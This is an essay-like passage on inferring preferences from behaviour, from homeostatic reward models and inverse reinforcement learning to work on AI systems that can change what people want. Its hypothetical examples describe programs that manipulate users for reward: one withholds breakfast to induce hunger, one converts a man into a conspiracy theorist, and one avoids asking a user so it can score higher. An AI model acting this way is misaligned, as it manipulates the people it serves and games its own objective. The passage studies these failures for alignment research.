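The rule doesn't clearly support B either. Measured by reward, eating a meal at an energy of 60 (20) is better than eating nothing at 95 (0), which agrees with B. But measured by the remaining distance to the target, eating nothing at 95 is better, because it leaves the animal 5 units away instead of 20. The two measures differ only by D(h), which is fixed before the animal chooses, so they always lead to the same choice at a given mealtime. D(h) is the shift c(o) that we couldn't identify from Ann's choices at noon.

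We can learn more if the animal can affect how hungry it gets. Going from 95 to 60 has a reward of −35, so an animal that follows the rule won't starve itself to enjoy a bigger meal. Its ranking of the states its body goes through over time therefore stays fixed. This ranking is closer to C than to B because it concerns energy, not feelings.

Like C's eater, Keramati and Gutkin's animals must rely on evidence, estimating from taste and smell how much a food will help. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain the yellow key, since water the animals can't taste seems to them to do nothing. It could also explain why animals enjoy saccharin, which tastes as though it contains energy but doesn't.

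The rule makes predictions that a bare table of values doesn't. An animal at 90 should be indifferent between a meal of 20 and nothing, because the meal would leave it as far above the target as it is now below. It should accept a meal of 10 at any energy below 95. If it refuses that meal at 92, something in the model is wrong. But Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food to explain overeating. With a bonus of 12, the meal of 20 is worth 2 at an energy of 95, and the animal eats it. If we could choose a new bonus for every food and portion, we could again explain whatever the animal ate.

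Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, show how to limit this freedom. They adopt Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal as a preference over histories, and fit one to the choices of rats offered two wells of sugar water. The ranking could depend only on the amount of liquid, the delay, and whether the rat went left or right. The weights on larger amounts and shorter delays were significantly higher for real rats than for simulated ones that chose at random. A single ranking of histories can therefore be informative if we decide in advance what may matter. They didn't study changes in thirst, but we could add thirst as a fourth feature.

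Balleine's results are a further difficulty for the rule. If a full rat knew that the lever produced pellets and could work out that they were worth −10, it would stop pressing. The rule gives the value of food when the animal eats it, but doesn't explain how the animal predicts that value. A rat that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards in each state has no experience to guide it in a new state, and may keep doing what it learned to do when hungry. But if a rat predicts the taste and checks it against its present needs, it can respond immediately, as the rats did to the salt lever.

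### Several needs at once

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews later work on the theory. Most studies still use agents that learn by trial and error and have no model of their own bodies or surroundings. The review proposes an intermediate kind of agent, which has a model of how its body works but not of where to find food. Such an agent could predict when it will be hungry, as people can. Having several needs makes it harder to decide when to explore, because an animal that has found water must drink but also look for food.

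Meeting one need can temporarily make another worse. In the review's example, an infected body raises its temperature, which moves it away from its usual target but helps it recover. Someone who judged each step separately would think the body had changed its target or made a mistake. The review also discusses targets that do move. These may be realistic, but they give the modeller another way to explain a refused meal. If an animal at 92 turns down a meal of 10, the modeller could say that its target had fallen to 95.

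A model from August 2026 combines changing priorities with a fixed goal. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated agent that must balance energy, safety and achievement. One part of the agent can act on any weighting of these three objectives. Another part sets the weights according to the current situation, and the researchers trained this second part only to prolong the agent's survival.

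Suppose eating scores 10 for energy and exploring scores 6 for achievement, with no other effects. If each objective has a weight of 0.5, eating is worth 5 and exploring 3, so the agent eats. If energy has a weight of 0.3 and achievement 0.7, eating is worth 3 and exploring 4.2, so it explores. Liu and colleagues simulated an agent whose weights on three objectives shifted as conditions changed. It survived better than the agents they tested with fixed weights.

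Description A fits the agent's weights, but its training goal never changes. We know both facts only because Liu and colleagues chose the goal and published the design. They call the weights "emotional preferences" but don't claim that the agent feels anything or that they have a complete model of human emotion.

The fixed goal may be something a rat wants, or it may only explain why the rat wants what it does. Rats may crave salt when they lack it because doing so kept their ancestors alive. Even so, a rat gnawing at a salt lever may just want salt, without wanting to survive or wanting its sodium to reach a target.

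## What a learner can recover from behaviour

Amir, Niv and Langdon had to decide which features of a history might matter before they could fit a ranking of histories to the choices of rats. Anyone who writes a program to learn what a person wants faces the same decision. Shops and websites record what people choose and when, but seldom whether they were hungry.

One method of learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring a reward function that would explain the behaviour. This is harder than copying the behaviour, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we need the rewards to predict what someone will do when her circumstances change.

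### A hundred lunches without hunger

Suppose a program has a record of 100 noons. The eater had a meal on the 60 days when she was hungry and took a walk on the 40 days when she was sated, but the record lists only the meals and walks. The standard logistic model gives the probability of a meal as

P(meal) = e^u(M) / (e^u(M) + e^u(W)).

In this model, people usually choose the option with the higher utility but sometimes choose the other at random, less often when the gap in utility is large. The odds of choosing a meal are e to the power of the gap. Since the observed odds are 60 to 40, the best estimate of the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The eater therefore seems to have a mild taste for meals and to have made a mistake on 40 days. A program that acted on this estimate would recommend a meal every day and be wrong on those 40 days. A longer record wouldn't help, because the estimated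 gap would still be about 0.41 after a thousand days.

Recording hunger solves this problem. The program can then estimate one gap for hungry noons and another for sated ones, and its recommendations are right on all 100 days. (Since she never makes an exception, the best-fitting gaps are infinite, so a programmer would normally add a penalty for large utilities.) But the program still can't determine which description of her is true. Fitting a separate model for each feeling, as description A suggests, would give the same estimated gaps as fitting a single model with the feeling as an input, as B suggests. The gaps would also be the same under C, unless the record included her energy too.

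*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. In one of its examples, a person's preferences depend on the day of the week, but the program ignores the date. Hunger is also hidden context if the data doesn't record it.

Hidden context can mislead a program even if it has to recommend the same thing every day. Suppose the eater is hungry on only 40 of the 100 days. The program would recommend a daily walk, because she walks more often than she eats and the logistic model reflects how often she prefers the meal but not how much. But on B's values, a daily meal is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 on average and a daily walk only 2.

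Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a program learns from comparisons between random pairs of options, its ranking matches that of a voting rule called the Borda count, which orders options by their average probability of beating the others. Suppose again that the eater is hungry on 60% of days, and that we add a third option, staying at her desk. When hungry, she ranks the meal first, then the walk, then the desk. When sated, she ranks the walk first, then the desk, then the meal. The meal beats each alternative 60% of the time. The walk beats the meal 40% of the time and the desk every time, an average of 70%. Adding the desk therefore makes the program switch to ranking the walk above the meal, although she still prefers the meal to the walk on most days.

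Developers have used such comparisons to train chatbots. People say which of two answers they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model to these judgements, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. In one data set that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, some raters were told to prefer helpful and honest answers, while others were told to prefer answers that refused harmful requests. A single reward model trained on both parts was not given the instruction each rater was following.

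Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. In their experiments, this revealed the conflict between the two instructions. Marking down answers with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers in which someone had tricked the chatbot into doing harm.

A wide range of scores for the eater's meal would be a sign that something might be missing, but wouldn't show that it was hunger. There might also be nothing useful to find, since a person who chose lunch by flipping a coin weighted 60 to 40 would leave the same kind of record. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors of judgement as hidden context too, but measuring the person's hunger or asking about it wouldn't help us predict the coin.

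### Looking in the wrong place

A program without access to the real cause of a preference may rely on something correlated with it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using a simulated robot that had to feed a patient with a spoon. They used a known reward function to compare pairs of feeding attempts, fitted a small neural network to the comparisons, and trained the robot to maximize the reward the network predicted.

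When the network had information about everything that affected the true reward, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the network lacked information about the food on the spoon, the robot succeeded only 4% of the time. It brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. A robot could therefore learn to feed someone without that information, but the network needed it to learn what counted as good feeding.

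A program could make a similar mistake if it lacked information about the eater's hunger rather than about the food. If her record includes the day of the week, and she happened to be hungry on most Tuesdays, the program may treat Tuesday as a reason to eat. It would then predict her past lunches fairly well, but give bad advice once she started having a large breakfast on Tuesdays.

Including every relevant feature is not always enough either. In another of Tien and colleagues' experiments, the network had all the information it needed and learned from 52,326 comparisons. It judged 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but the robot succeeded only 60% of the time. In the training data, the spoon had nearly always approached from in front of the patient. The network therefore learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot sometimes moved the spoon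 behind the patient's head. Similarly, a program that predicts the eater's usual lunches well may be wrong about what she wants in a situation absent from its training data.

A program can also keep separate evidence for each situation without estimating utilities. *Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) proposes a model in which people remember which options were acceptable in which context. When they face a new choice, they average over the contexts they recall, giving more weight to those that resemble the present one. This is close to description A, because the records for hungry noons and sated noons don't have to share a scale.

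In the version they develop, however, people recognize a context by the options available. At noon these are always a meal and a walk. If the eater was hungry at 60% of the noons she remembers, the meal has a desirability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, whatever she feels now. The same 60% caused the logistic model's error. Srivastava and Schrater allow that similarity could depend on other features of the context. If she recalled only the noons that felt like this one, the meal's desirability would be 1 after a pang and 0 without one.

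### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even a complete record of feelings and choices is consistent with many reward functions. The early paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out to characterize all the reward functions that make a given way of behaving optimal. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because it makes every action equally good.

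Less trivial alternatives arise because a person may choose something for what it leads to. Suppose a meal leaves the eater sated at the next mealtime, a walk leaves her hungry, and each later mealtime counts half as much as the one before. We can compare Ann, who has description B's rewards, with a new person, Dora.

| | Meal, hungry | Walk, hungry | Meal, sated | Walk, sated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
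| Ann | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dora | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

If we include all future rewards, a hungry Ann values the meal at 8 and the walk at 6, while a hungry Dora values them at 4 and 2. When sated, each woman values the walk at 6 and the meal at 4. So both eat when hungry and walk when sated, in each case preferring that action by a margin of 2. But Ann values eating when hungry more than walking when sated, while Dora values it less. B adds this comparison to A, and we can't learn it from their behaviour here.

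Cao and colleagues describe all such alternatives for a person who chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. We can pick any number w(s) for each state s, such as hungry or sated, and change the rewards to

f′(s,a) = f(s,a) + w(s) − γ × (the average of w in the state that follows),

where γ is the weight on the next mealtime. Her behaviour stays exactly the same. We get Dora's rewards from Ann's by setting w to −4 for hunger and 0 for satiety, with γ = 0.5. If γ is 0, so that she cares only about the present meal, we are back to the shifts c(o) that separated Ann from Cara.

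Cao and colleagues also show that if we observe an agent acting on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, only one reward function fits its behaviour in both, apart from a constant added to every reward. For example, if someone opens a sandwich stall on the walking route, Ann and Dora will be sated at the next mealtime whatever they choose, so the two options no longer differ in expected future reward. When hungry, Ann now prefers the meal by 3 and Dora by only 1. If their choices follow the logistic model, Ann eats at 95% of hungry mealtimes and Dora at 73%.

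The stall must change what the walk leads to without changing what the walk is worth to Ann. This condition is hard to meet. If she enjoys eating the sandwich on the way, the walk has become a different option for her, and the program would attribute some of the pleasure of the new walk to the old one.

We could also compare two people with the same rewards but different levels of patience. Stigler and Becker, who thought that tastes hardly differ between people, might accept this comparison, but a program that assumed equal rewards would misclassify any difference in taste as a difference in patience.

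Both methods assume we know how random people's choices are. This also lets the program estimate the scale of their values, which it could not do if their choices were perfectly consistent. If only today's lunch matters, Ann would take the walk on about one hungry noon in 20, and Beth, whose values when hungry are larger, on about one in 160,000. But if hunger makes people more careless, the program would infer that they care less about lunch when they are hungry.

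In some cases, no number of environments is enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) also prove this, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for situations that include an "exogenous" variable, one that changes unaffected by the person's actions or anything else in the model, such as the weather. We may learn that someone prefers soup to salad on cold days, but not whether she likes cold days better than warm ones. This result usually doesn't apply to hunger, because eating changes how hungry someone is. But if someone's hunger depended only on the time of day, we couldn't learn from her choices whether she would rather be hungry or full.

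The program may still be able to help her. It can recommend soup on a cold day without determining how she feels about the cold. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which rewards fitted to two environments lead to the best behaviour in a third, even though the true rewards remain uncertain.

None of these theorems can establish whether description A or B is true, because they all assume a single reward function for all the states and concern which function it is. They therefore assume that rewards when hungry and rewards when sated are on the same scale. Even if Ann and Dora each had a separate ranking for each feeling, the program would still return a single table, provided that their behaviour fitted one.

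Many results also assume that a reward's weight falls by the same proportion with each unit of delay, which Strotz found was necessary for people to keep their plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines other patterns of discounting and notes that the earlier identification studies it reviews all assume this constant proportion. Those studies therefore don't cover someone who plans to eat salad and then takes the crisps because they are in front of her.

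### Wants or mistakes?

The woman with the crisps may have wanted salad and given in to temptation, or she may have wanted crisps and planned badly. To decide between these explanations, a program needs information about how well she pursues what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

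For example, each row of this table fits someone who eats when hungry and walks when sated.

| Rewards | Planner |
|---|---|
| Hungry meal and sated walk 1, everything else 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Hungry meal and sated walk −1, everything else 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Everything 0 | Eats when hungry and walks when sated, whatever the rewards |

A program that accepted the top row would help her do what she already does. If it accepted the middle row, it would take her lunch away when she was hungry, and if it accepted the bottom row, it would have no reason to do anything. The top row gives a utility of 1 to whatever she chose, which is the same method that made a coin-tosser consistent.

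Observing Ann and Dora in more environments solved this problem, but observing her in more doesn't, because we can choose a new planner to fit whatever she does there. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the stranger ones either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the explanations in the table need little more than that, so they are among the simplest available. If we reverse both the rewards and the planner in any explanation, we get another of about the same length in which she wants the opposite.

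These results hold for programming languages in which such reversals and substitutions are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that a realistic account of a person would be much more complex than the ones in the table. It would have to specify, for instance, how much current hunger distorts her forecasts, as in projection bias, and whether the distortion is greater for chocolate than for fruit. They also point out that people from different cultures disagree about what is irrational, so an account of someone's mistakes includes judgements that don't come from observing her behaviour.

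This seems right for the office workers who chose fruit and then took chocolate. It matters less for the eater at noon, because "she likes food more when she is hungry and takes what she likes" is already a short explanation. But the claim that she dislikes everything she chooses is equally short, so simplicity gives no reason to reject it.

We don't seriously consider that claim about our friends. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that a program would need similar ones. They call these "normative assumptions" and say we can't deduce them from observations alone. People's words, faces and physiology are also evidence, but we need assumptions to interpret these too, since someone who always chose what she disliked might also say the opposite of what she meant.

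*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that uses such assumptions to infer preferences from behaviour. A simulated person walks through a town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. The program considers combinations of tastes, false beliefs, random errors and excessive weight on immediate pleasure. In one example, the person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. The program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. A program that doesn't allow for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as an error.

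The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar walks. Participants saw someone go to the café twice, then set out for it again but end up in a doughnut shop. They gave their highest ratings to the explanation that she had given in to temptation. This is some evidence that the program's assumptions resemble those people ordinarily make, though it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

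The program can find only the explanations that its designers included. In one version, the noodle shop is closed, and the program allows for the possibility that the person set out for noodles without knowing this. It has no variable for hunger, so if she had stopped for doughnuts only on days when she was too hungry to walk further, the program would have attributed this to temptation or error.

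### Preferences of a whole life or of a moment

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses a simplicity assumption in a different way. He considers simple artificial worlds made of cells that change according to fixed rules. An agent in such a world is just a pattern of cells, so we have to work out what it wants from the pattern itself. For a pattern that exists at time step i, he uses Bayes's rule:

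P(u | pattern at i) = P(pattern at i | u) × P(u) / P(pattern at i).

Here u is a utility function over complete histories of the world. The prior probability P(u) is higher for simpler functions. P(pattern at i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize u would choose to have that pattern at i. Oesterheld therefore relies on both simplicity and the assumption that the planner is roughly rational, which counts heavily against the explanation that the eater always takes the worst option.

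His method combines a feature of description A with one of description B. The options are complete histories, which include what the eater feels at every meal, so their description leaves nothing out. But he infers a separate utility function for the pattern at each time step, so the hungry eater at noon and the sated eater an hour later could rank the same two histories differently.

Whether her ranking changes depends partly on how much evidence we use at once. Suppose the want "eat at noon" is three binary digits shorter than the want "eat at noon if hungry and walk if sated", which makes it eight times as probable to begin with. A single hungry meal fits both equally well, so the shorter want remains eight times as probable. Over all 100 noons together, the conditional want fits every one, while "eat at noon" fails on the 40 sated ones. If a roughly rational agent takes the better option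 90% of the time, each failure divides the probability of "eat at noon" relative to the conditional want by nine, so the conditional want ends up vastly more probable.

If we judged each noon only by what she did then, we would conclude that she wanted to eat on some days and to walk on others, but from all 100 noons we would infer one want that never changed. However, Oesterheld's patterns contain more evidence than a single action. A hungry person's brain presumably includes whatever will make her stop eating when she is full, which would fit the conditional want better than a want to eat regardless. So even a momentary eater might have the conditional want. Simplicity doesn't favour A over B in the longer record, because a rule that switches between two wants must refer to hunger, just as one conditional want does.

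He includes the time step in the evidence for a separate reason. Without it, a pattern that appeared in exactly the same form on Monday and Thursday would have the same utility function over the whole of history on both days. Monday's eater then couldn't want lunch for herself without also wanting it for Thursday's eater.

### When the eater is still learning

People don't always know what they like before they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she prefers thrillers. A service that treated her early choices as informed would misjudge her taste. In the paper's model, a person receives rewards from a fixed function that she doesn't know at first. A program observes what she does but not the rewards she gets.

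The paper first assumes only that the person's average loss, compared with the best way of choosing, shrinks towards zero. The program can then do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose the last time she was in the same state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the states are hungry and sated, the bound on the program's total loss is at most 2 higher than the bound on hers, however many meals follow.

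But the program can't be sure of learning how much she prefers one option to another. Once she has found her favourite lunch, she may have it every day, whether it is slightly better than the alternatives or far better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating these amounts, there is some person of this kind for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

The program can do better if she keeps making occasional errors. Suppose she chooses according to the logistic model, using her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. The program can then estimate the rewards by finding values that match how often she has chosen each option. This calculation gave ln 1.5 in the example with a meal and a walk. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give guarantees for the estimated rewards in this case, but only conjecture that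 a program can also predict her choice probabilities with a small total error.

All this depends on recording the right states. If the program has no data on her hunger and recommends whatever the eater did the day before, it will be wrong whenever a hungry day follows a sated one or the reverse. If she is hungry on 60% of days, in random order, it will be wrong on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of days. Recommending a meal every day would be wrong on only 40%. The program might also wrongly classify her as still making up her mind, since her choices keep changing.

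If the record includes hunger, we can look for learning within each state. Balleine's full rats, for instance, kept pressing the lever if they had never eaten the pellets when full. A program that treated those first presses as evidence of preference would infer that full rats want pellets. One of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' measures of error gives less weight to states that the agent has rarely visited, since its behaviour there provides little evidence. This is a fair way to judge the program, but a program that scores well on it may still be wrong about a rat that is full for the first time.

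Their theory also can't represent real changes in taste, because it assumes that the true reward function stays fixed and only the person's knowledge of it improves. A program based on it would have to treat the vegetarian's years of eating bacon as a period in which she slowly learned that she didn't like it.

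## Which preferences should a learner act on?

The programs in the last section recommended lunches but didn't affect the eater's hunger. A program that runs her kitchen could. Suppose it decides whether she gets breakfast, which is worth nothing to her in itself. If she gets it, she will be sated at noon and take a walk worth 2. If she doesn't, she will be hungry and eat a meal worth 5. The program's designers have told it to make her noons as good as possible, judged by what she wants at the time, so it scores 3 more by withholding breakfast.

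If we subtract 4 from both hungry values, the advice reverses. A hungry meal is then worth 1, so the program gains 1 by serving breakfast. This subtraction is the shift c(o) that separated Ann from Cara, and noon choices can't reveal it. The shift didn't matter while the program only chose lunch, but now it determines whether she goes hungry.

Whether the program harms her depends on which description is true. Under description B, she ranks a hungry meal above a sated walk, and she may be as grateful as a guest whose host warned her not to fill up before a feast. Under A, she has no such ranking, and the program created one by copying two separate scales into one table. Its designers may not notice the error, because A's numbers look the same as B's.

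C's eater also goes without breakfast, because when her energy is low a meal is worth 5.5 to her and a walk only 2. This is a fault in our table, which lists the value of meals and walks at each energy level but omits how bad it is to have low energy. Keramati and Gutkin's rule includes this, so a program that followed it would serve breakfast.

### Programs that can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. It begins with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her case is like that of the woman with the crisps, except that the assistant can also influence what she wants. If its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may find that soothing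 her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content in a way that would have horrified her earlier self.

A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it by adding a set of "cognitive states", written θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. The program's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world. Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. A person who is full can therefore have a view about what should happen when she is hungry.

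A policy is a rule for what the program does in each situation. It is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

The main example is a man called Bob, whom a program can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If the program stops showing them to him, he goes back to normal.

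| | Program does nothing | Program shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Scored by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. The other Bob always wants to see it, even if he has recovered, so no policy is best by both standards.

One way to choose is to score each moment using Bob's cognitive state at that moment, then add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Over three steps, converting Bob by showing him the theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing totals 30, so the program converts him. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the program leaves him alone. The kitchen program follows the same objective when it withholds breakfast.

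Another way, called initial reward, is to evaluate every step using the cognitive state Bob started in. This protects natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the program starts, it keeps him that way, and draws him back in if he recovers. Initial reward can also push people into states they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A program that acts on his ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores every step at −10.

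Making the program less far-sighted helps in some cases. A program that looked only one step ahead would never withhold breakfast to improve lunch. But some influence pays off immediately. In another of their examples, misleading headlines please readers at first but later make them distrust everything the site recommends. A program that looks one step ahead chooses these headlines, while one that looks further ahead avoids them. Similarly, a short-sighted kitchen program might hand out biscuits at half past eleven and spoil lunch.

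### Is hunger an ambiguous case?

Suppose we treat hunger as a cognitive state and describe the options only as "meal" and "walk". The hungry reward function gives 5 to every meal and 2 to every walk, so its best policy is to always serve meals. The sated reward function gives 1 to every meal and 2 to every walk, so its best policy is to always offer walks. The case is then ambiguous, but only because our description makes the hungry eater demand meals even for times when she will be full. Few hungry people want that, unless they have complete projection bias.

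If we instead include hunger in the state of the world, along with the weather and the contents of the fridge, one reward function covers everything. This is description B, and a case with a single reward function is never ambiguous.

Neither treatment is quite right, because the eater gave her friend different answers about the same pairs of feeling and action, depending on how hungry she was when he asked. We can represent this by putting her hunger at noon into the state and her hunger when she judges into θ. Before dinner, she gives B's values. After a large lunch, she cuts both hungry values to a third, as in an earlier example.

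| | Meal, hungry | Walk, hungry | Meal, sated | Walk, sated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged when hungry | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Judged when full | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |

If the program chooses only lunch, she should eat when hungry and walk when sated under both rows, so the case isn't ambiguous. If the program also controls breakfast, it should withhold breakfast under the first row (5 against 2) but serve it under the second (2 against 1.7). Hunger therefore becomes ambiguous in Carroll and colleagues' sense once a program can cause it, provided her view of being hungry depends on how hungry she is.

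They are themselves less definite about hunger. Their notion of a cognitive state includes anything in a person that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs, moods, biases and preferences. They think that bodily urges, beliefs and fullness should generally not count as changes in reward, and they call it "debatable" whether someone's reward has changed when she declines breakfast because she has just eaten one. But current methods of learning from ratings or clicks mix fullness with everything else that influenced her choice, so in practice, what looks like a change in reward depends on which influences the method can separate.

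Carroll and colleagues argue that we still have to choose which preferences to use even if we add θ to the state, much as B adds the pang to the meal, and use one reward function for the enlarged state. A step may begin in one cognitive state and end in another, and its score may differ between the two. It may also differ under states the person isn't in at all. If the single function always uses the score from the current state, it is equivalent to real-time reward. Otherwise, someone still has to decide which score it uses.

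They also prove that once someone has decided, an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function can always express the decision. The proof includes the entire history in the state and gives reward only at the end. A fixed ranking of histories is therefore available whichever of Bob's selves the designer sides with. This is another form of the emptiness problem. We can describe a kitchen program that starves the eater and one that feeds her as each maximizing a single unchanging reward for her, so the existence of such a reward is no reason to prefer either program.

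### Eight objectives and one breakfast

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a program could follow. We can apply them to breakfast. Suppose the eater wakes up full after a late dinner, so she judges by the lower row of the last table. She normally has breakfast anyway, but the program can cancel it.

| Objective | Which evaluations count | Does it cancel breakfast? |
|---|---|---|
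| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Yes, 5 against 2 |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Yes, if the end is noon |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | No, 1.7 against 2 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the program | No, 1.7 against 2 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the program may not alter how they develop | No, the rule forbids it |
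| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the present step only | No, it gains nothing at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those she could have, and none may rate the program worse than inaction | No, her full self would lose |

Final reward depends on when the program stops. At noon the hungry eater rates her meal 5. An hour later, when the meal has filled her up, she rates it 1.7, and cancelling breakfast no longer looks worthwhile.

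Five of the eight objectives protect her breakfast in the first case, but they can also stop the program from feeding her. Suppose she wakes up hungry and normally skips breakfast because she is late for work, and the program could bring her toast. Initial reward and natural shifts reward use her hungry evaluations, which put the hungry lunch ahead by 5 to 2, so she gets no toast. Constrained real-time reward rules out the toast because it would change how she feels at noon. ParetoUD rules it out because her hungry self would rate the result worse than inaction. Under myopic reward, the toast has no benefit.

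This matches Carroll and colleagues' general finding that each objective either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. In Bob's case, ParetoUD allows only the policy of doing nothing. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in a real kitchen. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the judgments about which influence is bad are their own.

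A defender of real-time reward could say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad for Bob, he would have scored it at less than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that each Bob could then exaggerate his scores to outweigh the other's. Natural Bob could lower his score until conversion no longer gave the higher total, the other Bob could raise his, and so on without end. The full eater could likewise protect her breakfast by scoring hungry lunches at −50, and her hungry self could respond by scoring them at 500. Adding the scores makes sense only if all her selves use a common scale and none of them exaggerates.

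Knowing the right scores might not be enough either. In another example, a program can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. While she is tired she doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she wants the program to nudge her even on tired days. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but no formula that uses only the numbers could distinguish the two cases. A better model might include the differences that the numbers leave out, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could find and record them all. For the eater, it seems relevant whether she has asked for help keeping her appetite for a wedding lunch or the program is hiding the bread.

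### Asking her

A program could ask the eater for her conditional preferences, such as "a meal if I'm hungry, a walk if I'm not". Acting on these avoids the most obvious mistakes, but she can get them wrong. She may want salad today, say that she will want it tomorrow, and wake up wanting soup. A program that recorded her preferences only once would list salad for both days, so it should keep asking.

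In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking a man brief questions about what he would pay for a small violin, at different times and in different words. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. A program could take the average, give more weight to evening answers because it has fewer of them, or decide that the man's morning answers represent him better. It would also need to determine whether he cares about handmade things or just likes the word.

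Averaging the eater's answers favours the preferences she has when hungry. If she gives a share w of her answers while hungry, the average value of a hungry meal is about 1.7 + 3.3w, while a sated walk is worth 2 whenever we ask. The average therefore favours withholding breakfast once w exceeds about one tenth. The threshold is this low because she rates the walk only slightly above the meal when full, but rates the meal far higher when hungry.

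Nobody could collect all these answers. Armstrong expects that after one or two questions the man's attitude to the violin would change, which would spoil the later data. A reader objects that people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer, so the early answers may be the less reliable ones. Both could be right about hunger. A question about tomorrow's lunch may remind a full person how much she enjoys food when she is hungry, which improves her forecast, but it may also make her slightly hungry. Armstrong suggests making up for the missing answers by learning the general pattern from many other choices. If she always rates food lower after lunch, a program that has learned this can correct a single answer for the time she gave it.

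A learner can correct a person's answer only if it knows which way to correct it. Armstrong would look to her preferences about her own preferences. For example, the eater may be glad that hunger makes her eat but annoyed that the smell of a bakery does. At breakfast, the woman with the crisps may wish that she would want salad at noon. Such wishes seem a better guide than an average because they are directly about which preferences she wants to have. But they can also vary with circumstances. By noon, the woman may wish she had never started worrying about salad. Many people also hold such wishes conditionally, and would give up a diet, for instance, if it made them ill. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person can't directly express a preference about how her reward function changes, which they count as a limitation.

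### A program with a reason to avoid the answer

A program that learns what someone wants while already working for her may score higher, by its own measure, if it learns one thing rather than another. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with a machine that doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. The same arithmetic applies to milder options. Suppose the kitchen program assigns equal probability to the eater wanting soup or curry. It can make three bowls of soup or one of curry, and each bowl scores 1 if it is what she wants. If the program doesn't ask her, it makes soup, and its expected score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

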